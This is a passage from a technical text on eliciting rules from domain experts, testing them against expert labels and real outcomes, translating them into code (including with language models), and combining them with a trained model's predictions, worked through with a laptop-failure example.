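A mismatch between stated and fitted weights can also come from the measurement. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that the statistical model may have missed the expert's real policy, or the interview may not have let her express it. Correlated cues are a particular problem. If full disks and memory alerts nearly always occur together, it's hard to tell from a regression which one the engineer responds to, and different measures of importance may rank them differently. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* recommends using the expected change in the expert's rating for each unit change in a cue,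 because this shouldn't depend on how the cues are correlated.

### Justifying a conclusion in context

The developers of ripple-down rules also had reason to doubt experts' accounts of how they judge. The experts they worked with never described how they reached a judgment and only justified it, and their justifications changed with the context. Richards, who credits this claim to Paul Compton and Bob Jansen, regards such justifying as part of the nature of expertise, not as a failing.

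The eight computers in the earlier table show how this can happen. If a colleague asks why A is at risk when H is not, the engineer can point out that A's disk is nearly full. If he asks why A is at risk when C is not, she mentions A's memory alerts instead, because C's disk is nearly full too. Both are good reasons for the same judgement, but neither necessarily describes what she thought when she first saw A.

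Compton and Jansen's claim came from maintaining a medical system, not from an experiment, and "never" is probably too strong given what Morris and colleagues found. But it does suggest that limiting where a rule applies is sensible, because a justification only has to separate the cases under discussion and may fail on very different ones. Ripple-down rules therefore confine each new rule to cases that reach the rule it corrects, and Nikitin and Kaski allow a rule to count for less on cases less similar to the one that prompted it. These limits reduce the damage from an overgeneral rule, but they also give up some of the coverage that made the rule worth asking for, and they don't help if the rule is wrong about nearby cases.

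### When verbal reports can be trusted

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that researchers in most of the studies Nisbett and Wilson reviewed had asked participants for the wrong kind of information. People can report what they were paying attention to if asked immediately about a particular case. Their reports become unreliable when they have to generalise over many cases, remember something after a delay, or explain an influence they never noticed. In one experiment that Nisbett and Wilson cite, the researcher asked participants why they had taken more electric shock than average. The participants couldn't have answered from memory because they hadn't been comparing themselves with the others.

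Ericsson and Simon also cite experiments in which what people did matched what they said almost perfectly. In one, people stated a rule for sorting cards on every trial and followed it on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. This match is less impressive because they had just put the rule into words. Ericsson and Simon accept that people report less about steps that practice has made automatic. An experienced engineer, for example, may recognise a failing laptop at a glance. Their defence of verbal reports is therefore weakest for highly practised judgements, which are often the ones people most want to elicit.

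To learn how the engineer judges, it is best to ask her right after she judges a laptop what she noticed about it. Nikitin and Kaski instead ask which rule would give the right answer. She can answer that without remembering an earlier judgement, so Nisbett and Wilson's evidence is hardly an objection to it. Her answer is a proposed rule, which anyone can test on more cases.

A proposed rule can be better than the expert's own judgement. *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information* compared the weights fitted to nurses' judgements with the weights that best predicted the right answer. On paper-based cases, the nurses gave too little weight to consciousness level, breathing rate and systolic blood pressure, and too much to heart rate and temperature. Both students and experienced nurses used more cues than they needed. A short rule based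 on the three underweighted signs might do better than a rule that described these nurses perfectly, because the latter would repeat their errors.

### Testing a rule against labels and outcomes

A practitioner can check both claims about a rule with one set of cases.

1. Set aside some cases and have the expert label them, without seeing how they turned out.
2. Ask her for rules using different cases.
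3. Apply each rule to the cases set aside, and keep those it covers.
4. Calculate the share of these where the rule's answer matches her label. This is the rule's agreement with the expert.
5. Calculate the rule's precision on the same cases, using what actually happened.

The cases used to test a rule have to be separate from those the expert saw when writing it, because she can easily write a rule that fits the cases in front of her. It is also safer to collect the labels first, since stating a rule may change how she judges. Harries describes an experiment by Wilson and Schooler in which novices who analysed their reasons agreed with experts less than did novices who simply made judgements.

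Ericsson and Simon describe an early test similar to this one. People learning a concept wrote down their rules for sorting examples, and a week later they sorted the examples again using only those rules. Strangers also sorted the examples using the same written rules. The learners' second sorts matched the strangers' sorts more closely than they matched the learners' first sorts, which suggests that the learners had first used some knowledge they left out of the rules. Still, all the sorts agreed fairly well.

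In an invented example, the engineer labels 200 laptops, and 60 of them (30 per cent) later have trouble. She produces two rules from other laptops, and both rules predict trouble.

| Rule | Laptops covered | She labelled "trouble" | Had trouble | Agreement | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than four years old | 50 | 46 | 15 | 92% | 30% |
| Under 10% disk free and at least three memory alerts | 40 | 22 | 34 | 55% | 85% |

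The age rule matches the expert's labels very well but doesn't predict failures, because old laptops fail no more often than the rest. The disk rule predicts trouble well, even though it matches her labels little better than chance. Of the 40 laptops it covers, she labelled 18 as healthy, and 14 of those had trouble. A team that wants to predict failures should keep the disk rule and drop the age rule. It should also be careful with her labels, since a model trained on them would learn her bias against old laptops.

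An auditor who wants to know why the expert keeps sending old laptops for repair would learn more from the age rule. But high agreement between the rule and her labels doesn't prove that she judges by age, because old laptops may also have worn cases or outdated drivers. The auditor could show her imaginary laptops that differ only in age, much as Evans and colleagues used imaginary patients, and see whether her labels change.

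The expert's consistency also matters. If an expert labelling laptops follows a fixed policy but slips at random on one laptop in ten, even a perfect description of that policy will match only about 90 per cent of her labels. Two rounds of her own labels would match on about 82 per cent of laptops, because they match only when she is right both times (0.9 × 0.9) or slips both times (0.1 × 0.1). Researchers can estimate how often she slips by repeating some cases without telling her.

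An expert can test whether she has special insight into her own judgements by asking a colleague to guess her rules, a control of the kind Nisbett and Wilson proposed. If the colleague's guesses agree with her labels as well as her own rules do, her rules may only express what everyone in the office believes.

Forty cases give only a rough estimate of the disk rule's precision, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 71 to 93 per cent. The outcomes must also come from laptops that nobody repaired in the meantime. If the engineer clears the disk of every machine she is worried about, those machines will stay healthy and a good rule will appear imprecise.

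## Turning an expert's words into a rule that a program can run

A program has to be able to apply a rule before anyone can measure the rule's precision. The engineer's sentence, "low disk space and repeated memory alerts mean trouble", is too vague for a program to apply. Someone has to decide which stored readings it refers to, what counts as "low" and "repeated", and what the program should return for computers that don't meet the condition. The options depend on the kind of rule the program accepts.

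### What each kind of rule can express

The simplest rule compares a measurement with a threshold, such as free disk space with 10 per cent. Thresholds are easy to read and check, but they give opposite results for disks with 9.9 and 10.1 per cent free. They also work only on readings that the system keeps. Nikitin and Kaski's system summarises a computer's readings over a set period, and they found that about 32 hours worked best. A rule about alerts in the past two days would need its own count because it covers a longer period.

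An expert can combine yes/no conditions in any way using "and", "or" and "not", though some combinations get long. "At least two of these five warning signs", for example, becomes ten pairs joined by "or". Such Boolean rules also handle trade-offs badly. If the engineer thinks that many alerts make up for a disk that is only fairly full, a weighted sum would express that more naturally. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025), which describes a system for turning policy documents into rules, warns that a compact rule language may also miss conditions about time or probability. An engineer who says that alerts "usually" matter if they "keep coming back" is stating both kinds of condition.

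For text, a rule can be a search pattern. In *RuleChef* (Kovács, Verdha and Recski, 2026), a language model writes such patterns from labelled examples, and the researchers used them to find personal information in court decisions. One pattern matches "no." followed by four to six digits, a slash and two to four more digits. It found case numbers with 86 per cent precision. Patterns work better for things with a regular format than for things that depend on meaning. Across the versions the researchers compared, the best F1 score, which combines precision with the share of items found, was 83.5 out of 100 for dates, quantities and codes, but only 47.8 for people, places, organisations and the like. A search for "crash" in users' complaints would also match "no crashes since the update".

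Rules can instead test the structure of a sentence. *HEIDL* (Yang, Kandogan and colleagues, 2019) describes a system for legal contracts whose rules test who does what to whom, the tense of the verb, and whether words appear in dictionaries of related words. For example, a sentence whose verb is in a list with "notify" and "transmit" is probably about communication between the parties. These rules still work after some rewording, but they depend on the software analyzing the sentence correctly and on the dictionaries being complete.

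Rules about images need another model to find objects or measure shapes first. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Rapid Image Labeling via Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, built an image-labelling system called RAPID on top of such models. Its rules can test which objects an image contains, whether two of them overlap, their colour, number and area, and whether a number is above or below a limit. A rule consists of clauses joined by "or", and a clause is true only when all its conditions hold. One rule diagnoses glaucoma when the cup-to-disc ratio, a measurement of the optic nerve, exceeds 0.3089. Another labels a road photograph "highway" if it shows no people or more than five trucks, so it would also mislabel an empty mountain road as a highway.

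An image rule can't use a feature that the underlying model fails to detect, however obvious that feature is to the expert. RAPID works out its first rules from a few labelled images and lets a user edit them. Wang and colleagues simulated the user with a script that corrected one clause per round to match rules they had written. The edits raised accuracy on bird species from 67 to 86 per cent. On glaucoma, accuracy reached 85 per cent with or without the edits, but took 4 rounds with them instead of 21. The script always made the right edit, so a real expert's edits would probably help less.

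A language model can also check a condition directly. In *Language Models in the Loop*, Smith, Fries and colleagues (2022) wrote rules as yes/no questions. To find spam, an expert might ask, "Does the following comment ask the reader to do something?" The rule returns "spam" if the model answers yes, and otherwise abstains. A search pattern for the same idea would need a very long list of phrases. The engineer could use such a question to find complaints about computers that slow down when nobody restarts them, a problem that no reading shows. Criteria for scoring a language model's outputs are often written as yes/no questions too.

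The drawback is that the rule's behaviour depends on the wording of the question and on the model that answers it. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the same insurance questions in March and April 2026. Its accuracy rose from 96.6 to 100 per cent, although the prompt and the model's name had stayed the same. Accuracy could also fall without any change to either. The researchers' company makes a competing rule engine, so they have an interest in this finding.

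It seems safer to ask the model narrow questions and leave the logic to ordinary code. In the March tests, Claude Opus 4.6 got 7 of 68 questions wrong on a set of rules with nested exceptions, such as "required unless B, unless C". It got all seven wrong again on each of ten more attempts, though most of these errors had disappeared by April. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) found that dividing the work this way gave better results on a portfolio of 100 agreements. A language model working alone at low effort failed to give a complete and correct list for any of six questions that required one. When the model only read facts from the documents and rules assembled the lists, the system answered all ten test questions correctly.

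### One sentence, three programs

With the definitions used for the eight computers, the engineer's sentence becomes this in Python:

```python
def disk_rule(pc):
    if pc.free_disk_percent < 10 and pc.memory_alerts_2_days >= 3:
        return "trouble"
    return None
```

Returning `None` means that the rule abstains.

Her sentence has another reading, though. "Low disk space and repeated memory alerts mean trouble" could mean that either sign is enough, just as "smoke and flames mean fire" doesn't require both. A translator who understood it that way would write `or`:

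```python
    if pc.free_disk_percent < 10 or pc.memory_alerts_2_days >= 3:
```

Another translator might assume that computers without these signs are fine, keep the `and`, and change the last line:

```python
    return "healthy"
```

All three programs run, and all three return "trouble" for laptop A. They differ on the other computers.

| Version | Answer for A | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
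| Intended rule | trouble | 4 of 8 | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| `or` instead of `and` | trouble | 6 of 8 | 4 of 6 (67%) |
| "healthy" instead of abstaining | trouble | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 (75%) |

The version that returns "healthy" has the same precision as the intended rule, so testing precision wouldn't reveal the mistake. But it labels computer D healthy despite 14 memory alerts in two days, which the engineer never said to do.

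### Who does the translating

In the workstation system, experts stated their rules in ordinary language and people translated them into functions by hand. A human translator can ask the expert whether a rule requires both signs or either one. Hand translation is practical for the 20 or so rules that Nikitin and Kaski tested, but with hundreds of rules the experts would spend a lot of time waiting for a programmer.

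A structured form removes the need for a programmer. The engineer would pick "free disk space", "less than" and "10 per cent" from menus, and she would have to choose between "all of these" and "any of these", which would settle the ambiguity before it caused an error. *DALL* (2026) describes such a form for labelling text. The user groups relevant phrases, states which label each group points to, and chooses how to combine several labels into one. If two rules match, the longer one applies, or the newer one if they are the same length. But an expert can't enter anything the form has no field for.

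Before language models were good enough, researchers tried to work directly from the expert's own sentences using semantic parsing, which uses a grammar to convert a sentence into a logical formula. In *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations*, Hancock, Bringmann and colleagues (2018) collected explanations such as "True, because the phrase 'her husband' is within three words of person 2". Their grammar had 200 templates, and the parser was designed to return every reading it could find. For example, "right before" could mean "immediately before" or "to the right of".

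The researchers tested the parser on 30 explanations for each of three tasks: finding married couples in news articles, chemicals that cause diseases, and interactions between proteins. Only 10 to 23 per cent of the candidate rules were correct translations. Automatic filters then removed candidates that mislabelled the example the person had been explaining, gave every example the same label, or duplicated other candidates. Of the remaining rules, 84 to 89 per cent were correct. Most of the explanations that produced no correct rule used phrasing that the grammar didn't cover, such as "the order of appearance is X, Y" instead of "X comes before Y".

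A language model handles unfamiliar phrasing much better. The most detailed recent measurement is in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (Habib, Zhang and Haider, 2026), which used 714 sentences about who may do what in health-record, course-registration and conference software. For each sentence, Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, filled in a fixed template with the person, the action, the resource and any condition. An ordinary program then converted the template into an enforceable rule.

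The rules were faithful to 95.7 per cent of the sentences. That figure includes rules with minor problems, such as a name that was slightly too general, and only 77.0 per cent had no problems. When the same model wrote rules directly, without the template, 89.5 per cent were faithful. The researchers marked the rules with help from a language model, without knowing which system had produced which rule. Policy sentences are worded more carefully than what an engineer says while looking at a laptop, so her remarks might be harder to translate.

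Four of the 31 errors dropped a condition. The same error in the disk rule could remove the memory alerts, leaving a rule about disk space alone that would wrongly flag computer C. To catch such errors, Habib and colleagues used back-translation, in which a program writes the finished rule as an English sentence and a language model judges whether the original sentence states it. Back-translation and a few simple automatic checks together sent 10.5 per cent of sentences to a person for review and caught 26 of the 31 errors. Three of the five missed errors were dropped conditions. A model might also accept the `or` version of the disk rule as a fair reading of an ambiguous sentence. The engineer wouldn't, so it makes sense to show her the back-translation as well.

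Results are worse when the target is a difficult programming language. *Know Your Limits* (2026) tested models on turning legal text into code for Z3, a program that checks logical formulas. Claude did best, but about a quarter of its code had errors, mainly mismatched data types. Models also added assumptions that the text didn't contain. These can go unnoticed for a long time, whereas a type error usually stops the program.

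In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), three of the four translations into code ran but were wrong, and the author had accepted all three. The model was a January 2024 version of ChatGPT-4, so the error rate is out of date, but the way the errors escaped notice is still instructive. One statement required everyone who was blond or not wearing a tie to leave the room. The model's code returned "true" for everybody. That was correct for three of the four people tested, and the author overlooked the fourth, Alice, who wore a tie and wasn't blond.

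That model also left out time unless someone asked for it. If the disk rule counted every memory alert since the laptop was new, instead of only those from the past two days, it would work well at first but raise more false alarms each month.

Hidden test cases make rules drafted by a language model safer. Handschuh and colleagues asked a model five times to write a rule for "A claim above 500 francs needs a receipt", and checked each draft against six cases hidden from the model. Three drafts passed on the first try, and the other two passed after the model fixed a syntax error. That sentence was easy, but in a larger test with 12 policies, error messages that included the fix raised successful repairs from 8 of 15 to 14 of 15.

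### Checks before the system uses a rule

A new rule should at least give the right answer on the case that prompted it. Checking this takes one line of code and catches errors like the misreading of "right before". But all three versions of the disk rule pass, so it can't be the only check.

The next check is coverage, the share of cases a rule matches. It needs no labels, so it can be run on every computer in the company. Hancock and colleagues discarded far more candidate rules for being constant or redundant than for failing on the example they came from, 118 against 19 in the task about married couples. Kovács and colleagues try each new search pattern on generic text and reject it if it matches everything. The expert can help by estimating coverage beforehand. If the engineer expects her rule to catch one computer in ten and it catches three-quarters of them, she should review the translation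 again.

A rule also needs adequate precision on labelled cases that the expert hasn't seen. The difficulty is that a narrow rule covers few of them. If it applies to 5 per cent of computers, a team needs about 200 labelled computers to get ten that the rule covers, and ten are not many. These are 95 per cent confidence intervals for its true precision, calculated with Wilson's method:

| Right answers | Measured precision | 95% confidence interval |
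|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 49% to 94% |
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 60% to 98% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 72% to 100% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 83% to 94% |

A rule that has been right on nine of ten cases could be excellent or only a little better than a coin toss. If a rule is right on all *n* cases, the lower end of its 95 per cent Wilson interval is *n* / (*n* + 3.84), or 72 per cent for ten cases and 34 per cent for two. Kovács and colleagues use a lower bound of this kind when two rules of equal priority conflict, so that a rule that is right on two cases out of two doesn't beat one that is right on 95 out of 100.

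In one experiment, a rule for finding quantities matched only two items in the held-out data and was right about both. On the test data, it also matched case numbers such as 1432/03, and the F1 score for quantities was 5.7. The researchers then told the model in one sentence that numbers in this form were case numbers. The model revised the rule, and the score rose to 35.6.

Finally, the expert should look at a sample of the cases that the new rule would decide, because she may accept a line of code, or even its translation back into English, without thinking through the consequences. If the `or` version flags computer C, which has had no memory alerts, she will see that this isn't what she meant. Before a user of HEIDL approves a rule, the system shows up to four sentences that the rule labels correctly and four that it labels wrongly. It also shows how the results would change if the rule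 were added to those already approved, because a rule that looks good alone may add nothing to the others.

The last two checks can disagree. If the engineer confirms the sample but precision is low, the translation is probably right and her rule is poor. An unfaithful translation can also predict better than a faithful one. One person in the study by Hancock and colleagues explained that a couple was married because "husband" came right before the first name. A faithful translation was right only 13.6 per cent of the time, while a version that looked before the second name was right 66.2 per cent of the time.

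A rule that passes testing at one company still needs testing at the next. Nikitin and Kaski start with rules from the companies whose data look most similar and keep those that improve predictions on the new company's past data. Their published algorithm tests the absolute size of the change in performance, so as written it would also accept rules that make predictions worse. Their text shows they didn't intend this.

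### Counting the same evidence twice

An expert who has seen the training data, or a model's summary of it, may state a rule that only repeats a pattern in that data. Suppose that several laptops of one brand failed by coincidence, and the model's summary gives an 80 per cent chance that the brand matters. The engineer who reads it has no opinion of her own, so she also says 80 per cent, which is odds of 4 to 1. If the system treats her answer as independent evidence, it multiplies the two odds to get 16 to 1, or 94 per cent, even though her answer added no information.

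Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017), in *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*, call this "double use of data". To correct for it, they assume that the expert has already used Bayes' rule to combine the system's estimate with her own knowledge. The system recovers her contribution by dividing the odds she states by the odds it showed her. If she sees 4 to 1 and answers 4 to 1, the result is 1 and the system's estimate doesn't change. If she answers 95 per cent, or 19 to 1, her contribution is 19 / 4 = 4.75. Multiplying the original odds by 4.75 gives 19 to 1, the odds she stated. Without the correction, the system would have multiplied 4 by 19 and arrived at 76 to 1.

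In a test of this method, students and researchers judged whether each of 70 words, such as "disappointed" or "steel", would help to predict the star ratings of kitchen products from their reviews. The model had only 500 reviews to learn from. Twenty-two of the participants answered with sliders that started at the model's estimates. Without their answers, the model's mean squared error on new reviews was 1.835. Using the answers directly reduced it to 1.744, and correcting them first reduced it to 1.705. The correction helped for all 22 participants.

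The correction may remove too much. Among people who saw the model's estimates, answers correlated 0.46 with those estimates, and the correction reduced this to about zero. But a separate group who never saw the estimates still gave answers that correlated 0.33 with them, presumably because some words are informative and both the people and the data reflected that. The correction therefore probably removed some real knowledge. Predictions still improved, so removing the repetition seems to have helped more than losing that knowledge hurt.

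An expert's rule is harder to correct than these participants' ratings of single words, because she usually states it without a probability. The simplest precaution is to ask for the rule before showing her the model's estimates. In the experiment, people who saw no estimates reduced the error to 1.749, almost as far as people who saw them and whose answers were used uncorrected. But if an engineer formed her rule while repairing the same laptops that are in the training data, neither hiding the estimates nor dividing by the odds she saw would help, because her evidence came from the laptops and not from the model.

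The same problem can spoil the test of precision. If the engineer sees which held-out laptops her rule got wrong, changes the threshold and tests the rule on them again, those laptops have become training data. A team that expects several rounds of revision should keep another set of labelled cases that nobody looks at until the rules are final.

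## Combining expert rules with a trained model at prediction time

Even a well-tested rule will sometimes disagree with the base model, so the system needs a way to settle on one answer. It can average the two, as Nikitin and Kaski do, or let the rule replace the model's answer.

### The formula, term by term

Suppose the base model gives a new laptop a score of 0.30, and the system predicts trouble for any score above 0.5. The engineers have supplied three rules. For each rule, Nikitin and Kaski multiply three numbers: the rule's output for this laptop, the laptop's similarity to the case that prompted the rule, and a weight that reflects how useful the rule has been.

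| Rule | Output | Similarity | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Third | 0 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 0 |

The products add up to 2.0. The system converts this sum, z, into a score between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^−z). A sum of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and the score approaches 1 for large positive sums and 0 for large negative sums. Here the rule score is about 0.88.

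The final score is a weighted average, in which alpha (α) is the base model's share:

final score = α × base score + (1 − α) × rule score

With α at 0.7, the final score is 0.7 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.88, or about 0.47, so the system predicts that the laptop is healthy. With α at 0.5, the score is about 0.59 and the system predicts trouble. The prediction changes when α is about 0.66.

Alpha also limits how far the rules can move a prediction. When α is 0.7, the rules can add at most 0.3, so a laptop with a base score under about 0.29 stays "healthy" whatever the engineers' rules return. For the earlier laptop that had trouble after the model gave it a 3 per cent chance, even the maximum rule score of 1 would correct the mistake only if α were below about 0.52. Averaging is therefore least able to correct confident mistakes, which are a particular danger when the data have changed. In Nikitin and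 Kaski's study of product reviews, an α of about 0.85 worked well on two of the topics. At that setting, the rules can overturn a prediction only if its base score is between about 0.41 and 0.59.

The similarity term makes a rule count less for cases unlike the one it was written for. If the engineer wrote her disk rule for laptop A, a server with a very large disk might have a similarity of 0.1, and the rule would add only 0.2 to the server's sum instead of nearly 2. But somebody has to choose how to measure similarity. If the measure includes every reading, a laptop with the same full disk but a different graphics driver counts as less similar, even though the driver is irrelevant to the rule.

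In their simulation, Nikitin and Kaski avoided the choice by fixing similarity at 1. Every rule then has its full effect on every case that meets its condition, however much that case differs from the original. This is reasonable for a general rule, but for the disk rule it would bring back the false alarms on machines with large disks.

Fixing similarity at 1 also makes repeated rules a bigger problem. If the engineer reuses her disk rule for A, B and G, and the system stores three copies with a weight of 1 each, a matching laptop gets a sum of 3 and a rule score of 0.95. A single copy would give 0.73. The engineer has stated only one rule, so the system should merge the copies or train their weights together.

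### Training the weights

The weights can be learned from labelled cases. Nikitin and Kaski use cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the system assigned to the right answer. If the laptop above did have trouble and α was 0.5, that probability was 0.59, and the loss is about 0.53. Training adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the loss.

Each rule's weight changes by an amount proportional to the rule's output times its similarity. With a step size of 1, the first rule's weight rises from 2 to about 2.08 and the second's from 1 to about 1.02. The third rule's weight stays at 1.5 because its output was 0. Each change is also multiplied by 1 − α, so a team that relies heavily on the base model will learn slowly which rules are good.

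The same procedure can update the base model or leave it frozen. Freezing it is safer if the new labels are few and come only from laptops, since training it on them may make it worse at desktops.

The choice of training cases matters more than the optimisation method. Experts supply rules for the model's mistakes, and a rule is normally right about the mistake that prompted it. If training set the weight of the engineer's rule using only A, B and G, the rule would look perfect, and training would keep raising the weight because each increase would reduce the loss a little further. The training cases need to include E, where the rule was wrong and the base model was right. Old desktop data is also unsuitable, because the rule seldom applies to machines with large disks.

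A penalty on large weights helps stop such runaway growth. In *RLIE*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) used one when fitting weights to rules that a language model had written. Their penalty can also reduce a weight to exactly zero, which removes the rule. In a task about which headlines attract readers, it removed a rule that favoured urgent headlines.

A language model could also weigh the rules itself if its prompt included the case, the rules and their weights. Yang and colleagues tried this with DeepSeek-V3.2 on six text-classification tasks. The fitted formula was more accurate on all six, by 1.8 to 9.4 percentage points. Adding the weights to a prompt that already had the rules made the language model less accurate on five of the six tasks. Stronger models may have narrowed the gap since then, but a weighted sum also takes much less compute and is easier to check.

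### Four ways to set alpha

Nikitin and Kaski suggest four ways to choose α but tested only the first, trying several constant values and keeping the best. They found the choice vital to performance, though the best values were similar across review topics. The labelled cases used to compare values of α should resemble the cases the system will be used on. On the old desktop data, the base model would probably look excellent and the best α would be close to 1.

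A second option is to give the rules more influence where the base model is uncertain. Like showing the expert only uncertain cases, this misses mistakes the model makes confidently, such as the laptop that scored 0.03.

The third option avoids this problem by setting α according to how common similar cases were in the training data. The system could estimate this with kernel density estimation, which places a small bump over each training case and adds up their heights at the new case. A desktop like hundreds of others would get a high α, and a laptop with an unusually small disk would get a low one. But density is hard to estimate from many readings at once, because almost every computer is unusual in some respect.

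The last option compares all the training data with all the new data using a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. This would give one α for the whole batch. Either result could lead a team to choose the wrong α, for example if it used 0.9 when the test found no difference and 0.5 when it did. Liu and Gandy (2026) explain in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* that the test may miss a large difference when there are few cases and will almost always detect even a trivial one when there are enough.

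Liu and Gandy instead develop equivalence tests, whose null hypothesis is that the distributions differ by at least a chosen margin. A team that rejects this hypothesis has some reason to keep trusting the base model. It still has to decide how large a difference matters, and the test doesn't convert that difference into a value of α.

Seo, Arık and colleagues (2021), in *Controlling Neural Networks with Rule Representations*, train a neural network with one component for the data and another for a rule. They vary the balance between the two at random during training, so that a user can change the rule's strength at prediction time without retraining. They argue that the best balance differs from case to case, and that a rule should count for less in cases that closely resemble training examples. They tested the method on a double pendulum with friction, using the rule that its energy must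 fall. Strengthening the rule made more of the predictions obey it, but strengthening it too much made the predicted positions and speeds less accurate.

Their α is the weight given to the rule, the reverse of Nikitin and Kaski's, so a value from one system can't be used directly in the other. Their network also has to learn the rule during training, whereas a team using Nikitin and Kaski's system can add the engineer's new rule the same afternoon, with a weight set by hand.

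### Zeros, halves and rules that don't apply

The third rule in the worked example returned 0, which could mean either that the rule doesn't cover the laptop or that it predicts the laptop is healthy, with 0 as the code for "healthy". A rule of the second kind might be "plenty of free disk space and no alerts means healthy". Multiplying any weight by 0 gives 0 in both cases, so an expert's strong reason to think the laptop is fine has no effect on the score. Training can't correct this, because the weight doesn't change when the output is 0. The problem could affect many rules, since 142 of the 281 rules in the product-review study were for the negative class.

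One solution is to have every rule return 1 when its condition holds and give rules for "healthy" a negative weight. Yang and colleagues instead have each rule return +1 for one class, −1 for the other and 0 when it doesn't apply.

The coding can change the prediction even when the engineers' judgments stay the same. Suppose the third rule did mean "healthy" and the second rule's 0.5 meant "not enough information". Under Yang and colleagues' coding, the three outputs become +1, 0 and −1. The products are then 1.8, 0 and −1.05, which add up to 0.75, so the rule score is 0.68 instead of 0.88. With α at 0.5, the final score falls from 0.59 to 0.49, and the system predicts that the laptop is healthy.

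The 0.5 comes from the 2022 workstation system, in which Nikitin and Kaski let rules return probabilities as well as yes or no. An engineer can then express degrees of concern, such as 0.8 for a disk that is nearly full and 0.6 for one that is filling up. A team can use either a linear function or a sigmoid for smoothing, and can learn the weights or set them by hand.

Probabilities don't fit well into the 2021 formula, where any positive output raises the sum. If ten rules each returned 0.5 for "not enough information", with weights and similarities of 1, the sum would be 5 and the rule score would be 0.99. That score would indicate near-certain trouble even though none of the rules had enough information to judge. A weighted average of the same outputs would be 0.5. A team that prefers the sigmoid can first subtract 0.5 from every output, so that "not enough information" becomes 0.

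If no rule applies to a laptop, its rule score is the sigmoid of 0, which is 0.5, so averaging pulls the final score towards the middle. With α at 0.5, a laptop with a base score of 0.03 ends up at about 0.27. This never changes the prediction if the cut-off is 0.5. But a company that inspects every machine scoring above 0.2 would have to inspect every machine that no rule covers, because the rule score alone contributes 0.25.

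The order of machines on a repair list can also change. A machine with a base score of 0.9 and no applicable rules drops to 0.70. It would then rank below a machine with a base score of 0.6 and a rule score of 0.88, whose combined score is 0.74, even if the rules have no bearing on which of the two is more urgent.

Logarithmic pooling reduces the pull. It averages log-odds instead of probabilities, as *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, which here are the probability of trouble divided by the probability of no trouble. In an example from *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), one forecaster gives an event a 0.1 per cent chance and another, who knows nothing, gives it 50 per cent. An ordinary average is about 25 per cent, but the logarithmic pool is about 3 per cent, which is much closer to the informed forecast. For the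 laptop in the worked example, logarithmic pooling would give about 0.50 with α at 0.7 and 0.64 with α at 0.5.

A rule score of 50 per cent is uninformative but still has some effect on a logarithmic pool. The simplest complete solution is to set α to 1 whenever no rule applies, which leaves the base score unchanged. Nikitin and Kaski describe an extension of their formula that allows this by letting α vary from case to case. Yang and colleagues' formula includes an intercept, a constant added to every sum. With an intercept of −2.2, a case that no rule covers gets a rule score of about 0.10, which would suit an office where one in ten of the machines that no rule covers has trouble.

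None of these changes turns the final score into a reliable probability. Nikitin and Kaski warn that the output of their 2022 system isn't calibrated, so trouble won't necessarily follow in 59 per cent of the cases that score 0.59. Calibrating the base model and the rules separately may not be enough. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) cites a proof by Hora that a weighted average of two calibrated density forecasts, which spread probability over a range of numbers, is uncalibrated except in trivial cases. A company that needs real probabilities should compare the final scores with what happened to a separate set of machines and adjust the scores accordingly.

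### Choosing rules for a new organisation

A company that has just installed the workstation system has no rules of its own, but it can use rules from earlier customers. Nikitin and Kaski use maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to rank those customers by how closely their data resemble the new company's.

MMD uses a kernel, a function that scores how similar two computers are. With a common choice of kernel, identical computers score 1 and very different ones score close to 0. The squared MMD is the average similarity of pairs within the first company, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average for pairs with one computer from each. If the two companies have similar sets of computers, pairs from different companies are about as similar on average as pairs from the same company, so the squared MMD is close to zero.

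Suppose the average similarity is 0.5 within the new company and 0.6 within each of two earlier customers, a bank and a design studio. It is 0.5 between the new company and the bank, and 0.2 between the new company and the studio.

| Earlier customer | Squared MMD | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | 0.6 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.1 | 0.32 |
| Design studio | 0.6 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.7 | 0.84 |

The system would therefore try the bank's rules first. It would apply each rule to the new company's past data and compare performance with and without the rule.

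The printed algorithm uses the absolute difference here, although according to the text, a rule must improve performance. If performance without any borrowed rules is 0.80 and the required change is 0.02, a rule that raises it to 0.83 passes, but so does one that lowers it to 0.70. Implementations should keep the sign of the difference.

The check on past data is essential because MMD compares only the computers' readings, not what happens to computers with those readings. The bank and the new company might have identical laptops, but if the new company's software needs much less memory, a full disk will cause less trouble there, and the bank's disk rule will do badly despite a low MMD.

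Small companies are also at a disadvantage. Liu and Gandy note that the usual sample estimate of MMD is biased, though the bias disappears as the sample grows. The estimate compares every computer with itself as well as with the others, which raises the average similarity within a company. With only ten computers, these self-comparisons are a tenth of the total, so the company looks more different from the rest than it is.

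If the system tries enough useless rules, some will appear to help by luck. If each of 20 useless rules has a 5 per cent chance of appearing to help, one will do so on average. This is another reason to keep some labelled cases aside until the rules are final.

### Letting a rule override the model

Averaging makes sense for a rule of thumb, but a rule that is not open to doubt, such as a safety recall, should override the model. If a manufacturer recalls a laptop because its battery can catch fire, every laptop of that type has to go back. With α at 0.7, averaging would raise a laptop with a base score of 0.03 to at most 0.32, and the system would leave it in use.

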